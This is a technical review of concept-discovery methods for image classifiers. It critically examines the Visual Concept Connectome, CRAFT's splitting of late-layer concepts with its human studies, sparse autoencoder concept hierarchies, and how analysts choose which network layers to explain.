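*Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) explains one class at a time with a graph. Each node is a concept discovered at one layer, and each edge has a weight meant to show how much an earlier concept contributes to a later one. The last edges lead to the class.

The method starts with 50 images of the class and a set of layers selected by the analyst. It cuts the images into segments using the network's own activations, whereas ACE uses pixel colours. At the last selected layer, maskSLIC, an extension of k-means, groups the positions in each image's activation grid into segments. The silhouette method sets the number of segments based on how compact and well separated the groups are. The algorithm then enlarges each segment to the resolution of the previous selected layer and clusters only the positions inside it, using that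 layer's activations. It repeats this down to the earliest selected layer, so every early segment lies inside a single segment of each later layer.

Next, as in ACE, the algorithm passes each segment through the network as a separate image, so the surroundings cannot influence its activation. Separately at each layer, it averages the activation over positions and uses k-means to sort the segments from all 50 images into 25 clusters. It then removes the small clusters, and the centres of the rest are that layer's concepts.

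### Interlayer TCAV

Kowal and colleagues compute the edge weights with Interlayer TCAV (ITCAV). Suppose one cluster at layer *j* shows wheels and another at a later layer *l* shows wheels on a road. ITCAV trains a CAV, $v_j$, to separate the wheel segments from random images at layer *j*. It then tests whether a small step along $v_j$ brings the segments of the later concept closer to their cluster's centre, $q_l$. For one segment *x*, the sensitivity is

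$$S(x) = -\nabla \left\| f(g_j(x)) - q_l \right\|_2 \cdot v_j,$$

where *f* is the part of the network between the two layers and the gradient is taken with respect to the activation at layer *j*. The edge weight is the share of the later concept's segments, $M_l$, for which the step helps:

$$e = \frac{\text{number of segments in } M_l \text{ with } S(x) > 0}{\text{number of segments in } M_l}.$$

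(The published formula for *S* lacks the minus sign, but the explanation next to it requires one. Without it, a weight of 0.8 would become 0.2.)

Suppose a segment's activation at the later layer is (1, 1) and the centre of its cluster is (4, 5), so the distance between them is 5. If a step along the CAV for "wheel" moves the activation in the direction (0.6, 0.8), the distance shrinks by one unit per unit of movement, and the segment counts in favour of the edge. If a step along the CAV for "sky" moves it in the direction (−1, 0), the distance grows by 0.6 per unit, and the segment counts against the edge.

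Kowal and colleagues repeat this with 20 sets of random images and keep an edge only if its weight differs significantly from 0.5. For edges between the last selected layer and the class, they use the ordinary TCAV score.

The weights between layers are hard to interpret as measures of importance, because a cluster's centre is the average of its members. A step towards "wheel" moves segments that show less wheel than average closer to the centre and those that show more further away. If *f* were linear, the step would shift all the segments in the same direction at the later layer. If the segments were also spread evenly around the centre, about half of them would get closer to it however much wheels contributed. An edge weight can therefore differ much from 0.5 only if *f* is nonlinear or the segments are spread unevenly.

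### From brown patches to tow trucks

Kowal and colleagues built a VCC for the class "tow truck" from all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an older image classifier. At the first layer, a concept for oriented patterns and another for the colour brown both contributed to a second-layer concept for green and brown oriented patterns. At the eighth layer, concepts for wheels and for asphalt contributed to "wheel on the road" at the ninth. At the last layer, one concept showed tow trucks and another showed the background, including roads, trees, people and cars being towed. Both strongly influenced the class score.

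In a VCC for "church", concepts for roofs and sky similarly combined into one for a roof against the sky. For "jay", the researchers examined three layers of GoogLeNet. The earliest contained colours and parts of birds, and the middle one contained bird parts, branches and leaves. The last had one concept for blue jays and another for other jays.

The jays show that "finer" and "coarser" can describe either how much of the image a concept covers or how specific a category it is. A whole bird is coarser than a wing because it takes up more of the image. But "blue jay" is a finer category than "bird", and the network's task did not require it to tell one kind of jay from another. As concepts get larger towards the output, they can also divide a class more finely.

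### How much of the growth in size is built in

To check the segmentation, Kowal and colleagues measured the average segment size at four layers of several networks. ResNet-50 and VGG16 are convolutional, while MViT and ViT-b are vision transformers. The last column of the table gives the segment sizes calculated by cutting each image, and then each segment, in half.

| Selected layer | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | MViT | ViT-b | Repeated halving |
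|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (earliest) | 4.2% of the image | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 6.8% | 15.2% | 24.4% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 23.9% | 15.5% | 28.1% | 35.8% | 25% |
| 4 (last) | 47.9% | 46.8% | 50.1% | 54.1% | 50% |

Kowal and colleagues note that the segments grow with the receptive field, which widens from 43 to 435 pixels in ResNet-50 and from 10 to 176 in VGG16, and they call this "expected by design". ACE's segments, by contrast, covered between 1.0% and 2.8% of the image at every layer. This also follows from ACE's settings. It divides the whole image three times, into about 145 segments in total, so the average segment covers 3/145 of the image, or 2.1%.

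Nesting alone would produce much of the growth in segment size in VCC. The silhouette method cannot evaluate a single group, so it normally divides each segment into at least two. ResNet-50's segment sizes at the last three layers are almost exactly what repeated halving would give. The transformers are further evidence that receptive fields don't fully explain the growth. Their segments grow by a factor of five to seven, even though each position can depend on the entire image from the first layer on.

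The nesting also limits which early concepts the algorithm can find. If a brown patch extends from a truck onto the road behind it, and the last layer separates truck from background, the early layers can only return it as two patches. An analyst could test how much this matters by clustering each layer's complete activation grid without the masks from the layer above.

### Fewer concepts near the output

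The supplement to *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* compares an ordinary ResNet-50 with one from CLIP, a system trained to match images with captions. The table shows averages over a set of ImageNet classes.

| Layer | Concepts, ordinary ResNet-50 | Concepts, CLIP | Mean edge weight, ordinary ResNet-50 | Mean edge weight, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer1 | 10.4 | 11.1 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Layer2 | 8.0 | 7.5 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
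| Layer3 | 5.1 | 5.7 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Layer4 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.63 |

The number of concepts falls with depth in both networks. When Kowal and colleagues included every layer of VGG16, MobileNetv3 and MViT, the number first rose to about 20, 30–40% of the way through the network, and then fell to about two. Those two were usually the object and its background.

The rule for removing small clusters probably exaggerates this fall. VCC always starts with 25 clusters and drops those with fewer segments than

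$$Y = -102 + \frac{217}{1 + e^{-0.0004t}},$$

where *t* is presumably the number of segments at the layer. The average segment at ResNet-50's last layer covers nearly half the image, which makes about two segments per image and 100 per class. The average cluster then has 4 segments, but the threshold is about 9, so no more than 11 of the 25 clusters could survive. At the first layer there are about 1,200 segments, the average cluster has 48, and the threshold is about 32. The threshold is thus twice the average cluster size at the last layer and only two thirds of it at the first. The estimate is rough, but it means that one cannot take the counts as the number of concepts the network represents.

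The edge weights also don't reliably show how importance changes with depth. Kowal and colleagues conclude from their four-layer graphs that early layers have more but weaker concepts, and later layers fewer but stronger ones. In the table, the mean weight stays near 0.5 for the first three layers, as we would expect if ITCAV were mostly insensitive to how much a concept contributes, although high and low weights that cancel out would give the same average. The mean rises to 0.92 only at layer4, where the ordinary TCAV score replaces ITCAV. In the ordinary ResNet-50, a single CAV at this layer can only score 0 or 1 for the logit, which favours high averages. CLIP's ResNet-50 has a nonlinear step after layer4, and its average there is only 0.63.

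The graphs that include every layer show no common trend either. The average weight decreased towards the later layers in VGG16, dropped sharply just before the last layer in MobileNetv3 and stayed level in MViT. In ResNet-50 and ViT-b, it stayed fairly constant until it rose at the end.

### Whether the discovered concepts affect the output

Kowal and colleagues also tested whether the network uses these concepts. For each of 50 ImageNet classes, they discovered concepts at four layers and picked one at random from each layer. They then subtracted a multiple of its cluster centre, *q*, from the layer's activation *z* as the image passed through the network:

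$$z' = z - \epsilon \, \frac{q}{\|q\|_2}.$$

In every network tested, subtracting concepts reduced accuracy faster as ε increased than subtracting random directions did. For MobileNetv3, the area under the accuracy curve was 0.24 with concepts and 0.32 with random directions, where a smaller area means a faster fall.

A random direction is an easy baseline to beat, though. In networks with ReLUs, activations are never negative, so every cluster centre points roughly the same way as the average activation. Subtracting any centre therefore weakens the whole activation, whereas subtracting a random direction does not. Concepts from an unrelated class would make a fairer comparison. Because the test suppressed one concept at all four layers at once, it also cannot show at which layer the concepts matter most.

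Kowal and colleagues also compared a concept's edges with its effect on the class. They calculated the average path strength, which is the mean edge weight over all the paths from a concept to the class. For example, if one path has weights of 0.6 and 0.9 and another has 0.8 and 0.5, the average is 0.7. They then passed each concept's segments through the network and added up the class logits. Concepts with stronger paths tended to have higher totals.

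Depth alone could produce some of this correlation if it includes concepts from several layers. With the mean weights of the ordinary ResNet-50, a typical path has a strength of 0.59 from layer1 and 0.92 from layer4. Segments from layer4 are also larger and usually show more of the object. A cluster's total logit also depends on its number of segments, so a cluster of 80 gets twice the total of a cluster of 40 with the same average logit. Correlating path strengths with average logits within each layer would be more informative.

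### Differences between networks

In the convolutional networks, the number of connections per concept fell with depth, but in the transformers it stayed about the same until the last layer. The weights of the connections to the class also varied more in the transformers. Kowal and colleagues suggest that transformers are better at weighing concepts against each other and that this may explain their higher accuracy, but they did not test either idea.

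Concepts from the late layers of the convolutional networks tended to cover the whole object or the whole background, while the last layer of ViT-b had concepts of many sizes, from small patches to entire images. For tow trucks, over half of the concepts at the last two layers of ResNet-50 showed mainly background, compared with only one concept in MViT. An analyst who always picks the last layer would therefore get a different mix of concepts from different architectures.

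The training method mostly affects the concepts found at the early layers. Kowal and colleagues examined versions of ResNet-50 and VGG16 trained without labels using SimCLR, which distorts the colours of its training images, and versions trained on Stylized ImageNet, which replaces the textures. Both had fewer low-level concepts than the ordinary networks. This makes sense if the training taught them not to rely on colour or texture.

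A VCC with four layers takes about 15 minutes to compute on one graphics card, while one with all layers takes about 36 hours. Most analysts will therefore still have to choose some layers, and Kowal and colleagues list the lack of a method for choosing them as a limitation. They suggest building a large graph and removing the least important nodes, which would make the choice of layers depend on the edge weights.

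### Granularity without nested segments

Other methods repeat discovery without cutting early segments out of later ones, and most also find larger or more complex concepts at later layers. *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)* (2022) compares the last two blocks of ResNet-50 for the class "police van", with pictures as its only evidence. At the earlier block, the concepts matched specific parts, such as the emergency lights or the tyres. At the final block, one concept covered the entire upper part of the van and some buildings behind it. The paper notes that the final block's concept maps have to be enlarged twice as much as the earlier block's to fit the image, which may explain part of the difference.

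Studies of vision transformers have used sparse autoencoders for the same purpose. The most systematic comparison, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), trained a separate autoencoder at each layer of three networks: a transformer trained on class labels, CLIP, and DINOv2, which learns from images without labels. It described and categorised 200 of the discovered concepts per layer by hand, about 6,600 in total. In the label-trained transformer, colours and lines were common at the early layers, and objects became more common later. One concept at the first layer was an L-shaped corner, which registered only if it lined up with the square patches that the network divides an image into. One at a middle layer was the forehead of an animal of any species.

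The researchers and 16 non-experts rated a mixture of discovered concepts and single neurons for interpretability, without knowing which was which. The concepts were more interpretable than the neurons at every layer, but interpretability was generally lower in the middle layers than at either end of the network. Some middle-layer concepts were abstract, such as vanishing points or the narrow space between two objects. An analyst who chose a middle layer as a compromise between textures and objects could therefore end up with concepts that are harder to interpret than either.

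*VisualScratchpad* (2026) trains sparse autoencoders at six of the 24 layers of a larger CLIP model. It describes colours and simple textures at the early layers, objects at the middle layers and whole scenes at the late layers, and supports this progression with example pictures rather than counts. Its case studies use layer 18 because the concepts there correspond well to objects.

*Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs* (2019) counts the concepts found at each layer of convolutional text networks, assigning units to morphemes, words or phrases of up to five words. The lowest layers had more morphemes and words and fewer phrases, as expected in networks that read one character at a time and have small receptive fields in their early layers. In networks trained on translation, the mix stopped changing around the middle-to-higher layers. If image networks behave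 similarly, choosing between two late layers may affect the granularity of the concepts less than choosing between an early and a late one.

The method in *Understanding Distributed Representations of Concepts in Deep Neural Networks without Supervision* (Chang, Kwon and Choi, 2024) produces a somewhat different order. It groups whole images instead of segments. It starts from one target image and records which neurons at a layer are active. Then it finds the images, usually 5 to 10, whose pattern of active neurons differs least from the target's. Next, it selects about 9 to 15 neurons whose states best distinguish this group from all the other images. Every image with the same states for these neurons belongs to the target's Relaxed Decision Region (RDR).

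Chang and colleagues compared layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 of VGG19 for two images, one of consommé and one of a stage. They report that the lower layers captured spatial arrangement, such as an object's shape, and the higher layers captured details specific to the class. VCC found mostly colours and oriented patterns at early layers. The results probably differ because the methods treat position differently, so both descriptions could be true of the same early layer. VCC averages each segment's activation over all positions, which discards the layout. Each neuron in an RDR belongs to one position in the grid, so two images match if similar things appear in the same places.

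### Class-specificity

VCC examines the images of one class at a time, so it cannot directly show which concepts the classes share. Kowal and colleagues attribute the large number of concepts in early layers to colours and textures that many classes share, but they do not count these shared concepts. *Decompose the model* (2024) raises the same objection to VCC and CRAFT and instead finds concept vectors for a whole dataset, so several classes can share a concept.

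This difference may explain why the number of different concepts falls with depth in VCC but rises in *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025). That study labelled individual neurons at each layer of several vision transformers, and found colours and textures at early layers and specific objects and animals at later ones. Suppose ten classes share the same 20 concepts at an early layer, and each has 3 concepts of its own at a late layer. The number per class falls from 20 to 3, while the number in the whole dataset rises from 20 to 30. Both results are compatible with concepts becoming more class-specific, although the two studies also used different methods.

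Chang and colleagues base their claim about class-specificity on pictures, but a measure from another of their experiments could test it. In that experiment, they took networks trained only to tell cats from dogs and calculated the purity of 50 regions, which is the share of images in a region that show the same breed as the target. Purity averaged 0.35 for VGG19 and 0.41 for ResNet-50, compared with 0.30 and 0.33 for groups made up of the target's nearest neighbours. They do not report purity by layer. Calculating it with class labels at layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 would test the claim quantitatively. The number of selected neurons could bias the comparison between layers, because selecting more neurons makes a region more specific, and the recommended settings come from tests near the end of the network.

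Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026), in *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs*, come closer to a measurement with ResNet-34, which has four blocks of layers. They run k-means on the activations of each class separately and call the cluster centres prototypes. To classify a new image, they assign each position in its activation grid to the nearest prototype and choose the class whose prototypes receive the most positions. This vote is accurate only if the clusters are closely tied to their classes. They test the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs of ten kinds of objects (STL10) and 200 species of birds (CUB-200).

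| Test accuracy | Original network | Clusters from block 4 | Clusters from blocks 2, 3 and 4 combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.4% | 99.4% | 98.5% |
| STL10 | 86.1% | 85.5% | 77.9% |
| CUB-200 | 79.1% | 75.2% | 52.8% |

Including the shallower blocks made the segments more detailed but the vote less accurate. Boubekki and Clemmensen call the loss of accuracy slight, which is fair for the digits but not for the birds. The 52.8% accuracy on the birds is still far above the 0.5% expected from guessing among 200 species, so the combined clusters contain a lot of information about the class.

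The comparison is between one block and a combination of three, not between separate layers, and its result depends on how the three are combined. The published formula scales each block's activation to a length of 1, then divides it by the block's number of channels, which is 128 for block 2, 256 for block 3 and 512 for block 4. Block 2 therefore gets about 76% of the total weight in the squared distances, block 3 gets 19% and block 4 gets 5%. The result is probably a better guide to block 2 than to an even mixture of the three.

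### Following concepts and their importance through the network

If the concepts at a late layer are more class-specific, earlier concepts may have changed between layers, or new ones may have replaced them. To find out which, the analyst has to match concepts between layers. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) propose a way to do this. They train a sparse autoencoder for each layer at several points during the transformer's training, using activations from the CLS token, an extra token that summarises the whole image. Class-specificity is among the properties they investigate.

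Järve and colleagues compare concepts by how they rank the images. A concept that is strongest in roughly the same images at two layers counts as similar, even if its direction has changed. They measure this similarity in two ways and use the higher value. One way is to apply the first layer's autoencoder directly to the second layer, which can miss a concept that is still there but has changed direction. The other is to find the best match among the concepts of the second layer's own autoencoder, which fails if that autoencoder did not learn the concept.

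They found that the layer where a concept is easiest to detect can change during training. Most of these shifts happened early in training, and more of them were towards earlier layers than towards deeper ones. A layer that works well for detecting a concept in one version of a network may therefore not work as well in a version with less training.

Importance is harder to follow than the concepts themselves. Graziani, O' Mahony and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, describe a method that could be repeated at any layer. It applies singular value decomposition to the activations of the whole dataset, which gives a set of directions at right angles to one another, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. It then ranks the directions for each class. For each image, the method multiplies the activation by the gradient of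 the class score, averages over positions and calculates how much of the result lies along each direction. The importance of a direction for class *k* is

$$z_k = \frac{g_k - g_k^-}{\sigma_k^-},$$

where $g_k$ is the average for the images of the class, $g_k^-$ is the average for all other images, and $\sigma_k^-$ is the standard deviation among the others. Finally, the method clusters the images that are strongest along each top-ranked direction and splits directions that mix unrelated things. One direction for "police van", for example, combined the vans' tyres and lettering with the chests of dogs.

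This score combines importance with class-specificity, which complicates comparisons between layers. If a direction has an average effect of 0.6 for zebras and 0.1 for other images, with a standard deviation of 0.25, its score is 2. At a layer where the standard deviation is 0.1, the same averages give a score of 5, although the direction affects zebras no more than at the first layer. The granularity also depends on a distance threshold in the clustering step. A threshold that works at one layer will produce more clusters at another where the activations are further apart.

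Graziani and colleagues took nearly all their results from Mixed_7b, a layer close to the output of Inception-V3. Across layers, they compared only how similar the discovered concepts were to single channels. At five layers, from Mixed_5b to Mixed_7c, the cosine similarity between a concept and any one channel was always below 0.5, so no concept was identical to a channel. A concept could still depend partly on one channel, since at a cosine of 0.5 the channel would account for a quarter of the concept vector's squared length. The comparison does not show how granularity or importance changes with depth.

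Boubekki and Clemmensen produce importance maps at several depths, but only the map for the last block comes directly from the classifier's weights. For each shallower block, they enlarge the map from the block above and average it within the new segments. If a wing has an importance of 0.8 at the last block and splits into a dark and a light stripe at the block below, both stripes start from 0.8, even if the network uses only one of them.

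## Splitting a late-layer concept at an earlier layer, and testing the result with people

CRAFT discovers concepts at one late layer and returns to an earlier layer only to split concepts that the analyst cannot make sense of. Repeating discovery at every layer would instead produce a long list of concepts, including many that the analyst doesn't need. Fel and colleagues tested with 73 people whether splitting concepts at an earlier layer makes them clearer.

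### How CRAFT splits a concept

Fel and colleagues blame unclear late-layer concepts on neural collapse, which may merge things that an earlier layer still keeps apart.

The first factorisation, at the late layer, gives each image crop *i* a strength $U_{ij}$ for each concept *j*. If concept *j* is unclear, CRAFT keeps the crops

$$\mathcal{C}_j = \{\, i : U_{ij} > \lambda_j \,\},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the 90th percentile of that concept's strengths. These are the 10% of crops that express the concept most strongly. CRAFT then computes their activations at an earlier layer and applies NMF again. The new directions are the sub-concepts of *j*. Repeating this at still earlier layers produces a tree of concepts for the class.

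In the published example, Fel and colleagues take one late-layer concept, C<sub>1</sub>, from the ImageNet class "parachute" and divide it at an earlier layer into sub-concepts such as C<sub>11</sub> and C<sub>12</sub>. They show each sub-concept as an unnamed group of crops, so readers have to work out what its crops have in common.

Of 1,000 crops from photographs of parachutes, C<sub>1</sub> would pass on 100. Suppose these show striped and plain canopies, and the late layer gives both kinds nearly the same activation. An earlier layer with more detail about texture might separate them enough for NMF to find a direction for each.

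The 10% rule selects 100 of the 1,000 crops however common the concept is. If 300 crops show a canopy, the second factorisation leaves out 200 of them. If only 20 do, at least 80 of the selected crops show something else. The selected crops also include the concept's surroundings. If most canopies appear against the sky, NMF may return "blue sky" as a sub-concept of the canopy, although the sky is only background. Because the crops stay the same size, a sub-concept covers a narrower range of things than its parent but not necessarily a smaller part of the image, unlike the nested segments of a Visual Concept Connectome.

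Fel and colleagues say that CRAFT identifies the relevant layers automatically, but their description gives no rule for deciding when a concept is unclear, how far back to go or when to stop. The analyst therefore still chooses the layers, but can choose them separately for each concept. ACE amounts to a single step of the same scheme, because it takes images that belong together at the output, where they share a class, and divides them at an earlier layer.

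### Two tests of coherence

The participants were unpaid volunteers. The 36 experts worked in machine learning and had answered an announcement in the researchers' own laboratory or company. The other 37 had no expertise in the field. Everyone took both tests.

In the first test, participants saw five crops from one class and had to pick the one that came from a different concept. They did this 15 times with concepts from the late layer and 15 times with sub-concepts. In the second test, they saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and chose which of the two groups it fit better. They did this 15 times. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

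| | Experts | Non-experts | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the intruder, late-layer concepts | 70.19% (379 of 540) | 61.08% (339 of 555) | 20% |
| Found the intruder, sub-concepts | 74.81% (404 of 540) | 67.03% (372 of 555) | 20% |
| *p*-value of the difference | 0.18 | 0.043 | |
| Chose the sub-concept as the better fit | 76.1% (411 of 540) | 74.95% (416 of 555) | 50% |

The gain in the intruder test is small: on average, each participant found less than one more intruder out of 15. The gain is statistically significant only for the non-experts, but this does not mean that splitting helps them more than it helps experts. The two groups' gains differ by 1.3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 4 points assuming all answers are independent.

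The answers are probably not independent, because the appendix describes 15 trials per condition in random order, which suggests that everyone saw the same ones. If so, the result is based on at most 15 sub-concepts, however many people took part. The gain for both groups together is 5.3 points, and a single trial going from 20% correct to 100% would raise the average of 15 trials by that much. We would need the results for each trial, or a test with many more concepts, to know whether splitting helps with most concepts.

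In the second test, participants preferred the sub-concept about three times out of four, and the *p*-value was below 0.001 for both groups. This result is much clearer, but the test favours the sub-concept from the start, because splitting a group never increases the average squared distance between its members and their group's centre. Suppose four crops have the values 1, 2, 8 and 9 on some scale of appearance. Their average squared distance from their common centre, 5, is 12.5. Splitting them into {1, 2} and {8, 9} reduces it to 0.25. Even a split that pairs dissimilar crops, {1, 8} and {2, 9}, reduces it slightly, to 12.25.

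People would hardly notice any benefit from the senseless split, so they would choose each group about half the time. A preference of 75% is therefore good evidence that the sub-concepts follow differences people can see, but weaker evidence that the parent concepts were unclear. Most people would say that a picture of a red apple fits better among red apples than among apples in general, even though "apple" is a clear concept.

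In a separate experiment, Fel and colleagues tested whether explanations help people predict a network's decisions. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images together with the network's predictions and an explanation, then predicted its output for seven new images. The utility score is their average accuracy divided by that of people who received no explanations. For a network that distinguishes huskies from wolves, CRAFT scored 1.53 and ACE 1.15. For kit foxes and red foxes, the scores were 0.87 and 0.78, so people did worse with the explanations than without them.

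The experiment did not compare explanations with and without sub-concepts, so it does not show whether splitting makes an explanation more useful, even for two such similar foxes, where one might expect finer concepts to help most.

### Whether the earlier layer makes the difference

A sub-concept comes from an earlier layer than its parent and from a tenth of the crops. The tests with people changed both the layer and the crops at once.

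| Crops in the factorisation | Late layer | Earlier layer |
|---|---|---|
| All crops of the class | Parent concepts, tested | Not tested |
| The 10% that express the parent most strongly | Not tested | Sub-concepts, tested |

The most important missing comparison, in the lower left, is to factorise the same 10% of crops again at the late layer and give the results to people in the same tests. If these groups were as coherent as the sub-concepts from the earlier layer, the narrower selection of crops would explain the gain. If they were no more coherent than the parents, the earlier layer would explain it. The CRAFT paper does not report this control in its main text or appendix. It also does not name the layers used in the tests, so it is unclear how far back the sub-concepts came from.

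One reason to expect finer concepts even without a change of layer is that the second factorisation has fewer crops per concept. Fel and colleagues used 25 concepts in all their experiments. If one assigns each crop to its strongest concept, the first factorisation averages 40 crops per concept, from 1,000 crops, and the second averages 4, from 100. Groups of 4 can be much more specific than groups of 40 at any layer.

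But a second factorisation at the late layer might find nothing new. If the first had reproduced the activations exactly, every selected crop would already be a mixture of the original 25 directions, and NMF could return the same directions again. In practice, the first factorisation is inexact, and some of what it leaves out may be detail that distinguishes the selected crops. How much of that detail people could recognise would have to be tested, especially since distinctions within a class can survive neural collapse in some networks.

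If earlier layers group crops more by colour, the sub-concepts could do better in the intruder test without being closer to what the network uses for its prediction. As a sanity check, Fel and colleagues ran CRAFT on a ResNet-50 with random weights and got concepts based mainly on colour. People can easily spot an intruder of a different colour, even when the concepts come from a network that has learned nothing. Testing with greyscale crops would show how much colour contributes.

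### Finer concepts from labelled parents

CRAFT lacks a control to test whether one layer can supply concepts at more than one level of detail. Two studies from 2026 suggest that it can, though they use sparse autoencoders instead of NMF and examine different networks.

Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) introduce Multi-Level Concept Splitting (MLCS) in *Digging Deeper*. Unlike CRAFT, MLCS starts with labelled concepts. They train a model to predict coarse concepts, such as "contains fruit", and to base its final answer on them. The model represents each coarse concept by an embedding, a list of 16 numbers that also carries information about the particular image. MLCS looks for finer concepts in these embeddings, without going back to an earlier layer.

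It does so with a sparse autoencoder that has two levels. The upper level has 4,096 directions, of which the 32 strongest stay active for each embedding. Each upper direction has its own dictionary of 512 finer directions, and up to 16 of these can be active, but only if the upper direction is. Leaving out constants, the reconstruction of an embedding is

$$\hat e = \sum_{\ell} \left( z_\ell d_\ell + \sum_{s} z_{\ell s} d_{\ell s} \right),$$

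where the sums run over the active directions, the *d* are directions and the *z* their strengths. For an image with a red apple, $d_\ell$ might stand for "apple" and $d_{\ell s}$ for the correction that makes it a red one.

Hill and colleagues tested this on PseudoKitchens-2, a set of computer-generated kitchen scenes in which the task is to recognise the recipe. The model learned from labels for groups such as fruit and vegetables, but not from labels for individual ingredients or for varieties of apple, potato and pepper. The researchers used the ingredient and variety labels only to check the discovered concepts, which predicted them with an average AUROC of 0.80 for ingredients and 0.79 for varieties, where 0.5 is chance.

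Hill and colleagues matched each hidden label to the discovered concept that fitted it best, and counted the match only if its AUROC was above 0.7. Most varieties had a match in every run, but the averages leave out discovered concepts without one. Those concepts may have been meaningless or merely unexpected, and no people judged them.

The recipe task also depends on the varieties, because apple crumble requires one particular variety of apple and the salad uses the other four. An ordinary classifier trained to recognise parachutes doesn't need to distinguish striped canopies from plain ones. MLCS therefore shows that two finer levels can coexist in one embedding when the task depends on them. For CRAFT to work without its earlier layer, the late layer would need to preserve finer distinctions even when the task doesn't depend on them.

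Across the study's five datasets, correcting the discovered concepts by hand often made the models more accurate at their tasks, but it sometimes made them less accurate, particularly on PseudoKitchens-2. Hill and colleagues suspect that errors or biases in the labels MLCS produced caused these drops.

### Hierarchies of discovered concepts

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, used no labelled parent concepts. They trained six types of sparse autoencoder on the image embeddings of CLIP and DINOv2 and on activations from one layer of Gemma-4, a model that processes images and text. Each autoencoder had about 6,100 directions, or features. They looked for pairs in which one feature is a more specific version of the other, such as "tennis racket" and "tennis".

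For five of the six types, they inferred these pairs from which features are active together. A feature *p* becomes the parent of *c* if it is nearly always active when *c* is. To measure this, they added up the activations of *c* over the images where *p* is also active, and divided by the sum of *c*'s activations over all images. Suppose "tennis racket" has activations of 10, 6, 3 and 1 on four images, and "tennis" is active on the first three. The result is 19/20, or 0.95, which is above the threshold of 0.9, so "tennis" becomes the parent of "tennis racket". The sixth type, H-SAE, has a fixed hierarchy of 361 parents with 16 children each.

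The table gives the results for CLIP, averaged over three training runs. Level 1 contains the most general concepts.

| Type of autoencoder | Features in the hierarchy | Deepest level | Features at level 3 or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK (standard) | 2,120 | 3.7 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 2.7 | 3 |
| ArchMSAE | 1,012 | 3.0 | 2 |
| ActMSAE | 3,341 | 5.7 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE (fixed hierarchy) | 6,137 | 2.0 | 0 |

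The remaining type, MP-SAE, produced no hierarchy on CLIP, probably because its training makes similar features less likely to be active together. All the autoencoders received the same embeddings, so the differences come from the discovery method and not from the layer. With most types, nearly all the features are on two levels. ActMSAE, which learns to reconstruct the embedding with anything from 64 active features to all of them, has about a third of its features on deeper levels. In one of its hierarchies, "birds" includes chickens, which divide further into roosters, hens and eggs. (It also includes angels, presumably because of their wings.)

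ActMSAE's hierarchy is less detailed than its number of levels suggests. Concepts become clearly more specific from the first level to the second, but hardly at all after that. About 1,700 of its features on CLIP have a sibling so similar that both are active on more than half of the images where either is active. Grandien and colleagues consider these features potentially redundant.

In all the types, many parents activated less strongly as their children activated more strongly, although one would expect strong evidence for a tennis racket to come with strong evidence for tennis. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption. It could distort importance scores, because removing "tennis" from an activation would have little effect if "tennis racket" had taken over most of its strength. The parent would then seem unimportant in the images that show its children most clearly.

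H-SAE's results seem to conflict with those of MLCS, even though Hill and colleagues based their autoencoder on the same design. In H-SAE, the children were often incoherent and, if anything, more general than their parents. The results may differ because MLCS works on embeddings that labels have already organised around coarse concepts, or because Hill and colleagues scored only the children that matched a hidden label, whereas Grandien and colleagues scored all of them.

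The monosemanticity score measures how specific a feature is. It is the average similarity between images, weighted by how strongly each activates the feature. A feature for tennis rackets should score higher than one for tennis, because its images are more alike. Grandien and colleagues checked this on ImageNet's hierarchy of classes, where the more specific class had the higher score in 94% of the pairs. But these are clean categories that people defined, and discovered features can be much messier.

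In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) had a language model guess what a feature responds to, based on captions of image patches and the feature's activations. A language model then used this guess to predict the activations on other patches. They took more accurate predictions to mean a more interpretable feature, and validated this measure in a user study. Established interpretability measures did not correlate with this measure or with one another. A hierarchy that looks well ordered by the monosemanticity score may therefore look less so to people.

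### People's judgements at several layers

In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, people rated concepts discovered at every layer of a network and generally found those from the middle layers less interpretable than those from early or late layers. If the same holds for the networks that CRAFT explains, splitting an unclear late-layer concept at a middle layer could produce several concepts that are even harder to understand. However, the study used transformers and sparse autoencoders, and its raters judged concepts from each layer in general, rather than those obtained by splitting unclear late-layer concepts. The average rating can be lower at a middle layer even if splitting would make every unclear late-layer concept clearer.

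*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) also used human participants to compare single neurons with features from dictionary methods, which include sparse autoencoders and NMF. The comparison helps an analyst choose between neurons and discovered concepts. But an advantage over neurons does not by itself mean that a layer's concepts are easy to understand, because the neurons at that layer may be unusually confusing.

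Testing CRAFT's claim about layers would require participants to judge the same crops grouped in different ways. An experiment could take the 10% of crops for each unclear concept, factorise them at the late layer and at several earlier ones, using the same number of concepts each time, and repeat the intruder test for each result. The set of crops would then be equally narrow in every condition, so any difference in accuracy would come from the layer.

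## Choosing the layer automatically, or merging concept vectors from several layers

An analyst who trains CAVs at nine layers gets nine sets of scores and has to decide which to believe. Some researchers have proposed rules for picking one layer, while others merge the vectors from all the layers into one. Most of the evidence on both approaches comes from labelled concepts, and both are harder to apply to concepts found automatically.

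### Picking a layer for a labelled concept

In *Concept Probing*, De Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite (2025) propose a method, tested on several networks and datasets, that picks a layer separately for each labelled concept. It looks for the layer where a probe should work best, based on how informative the layer's activations are about the concept and how regular they are with respect to it. A probe is a classifier that recognises the concept from activations, and a CAV comes from a linear probe.

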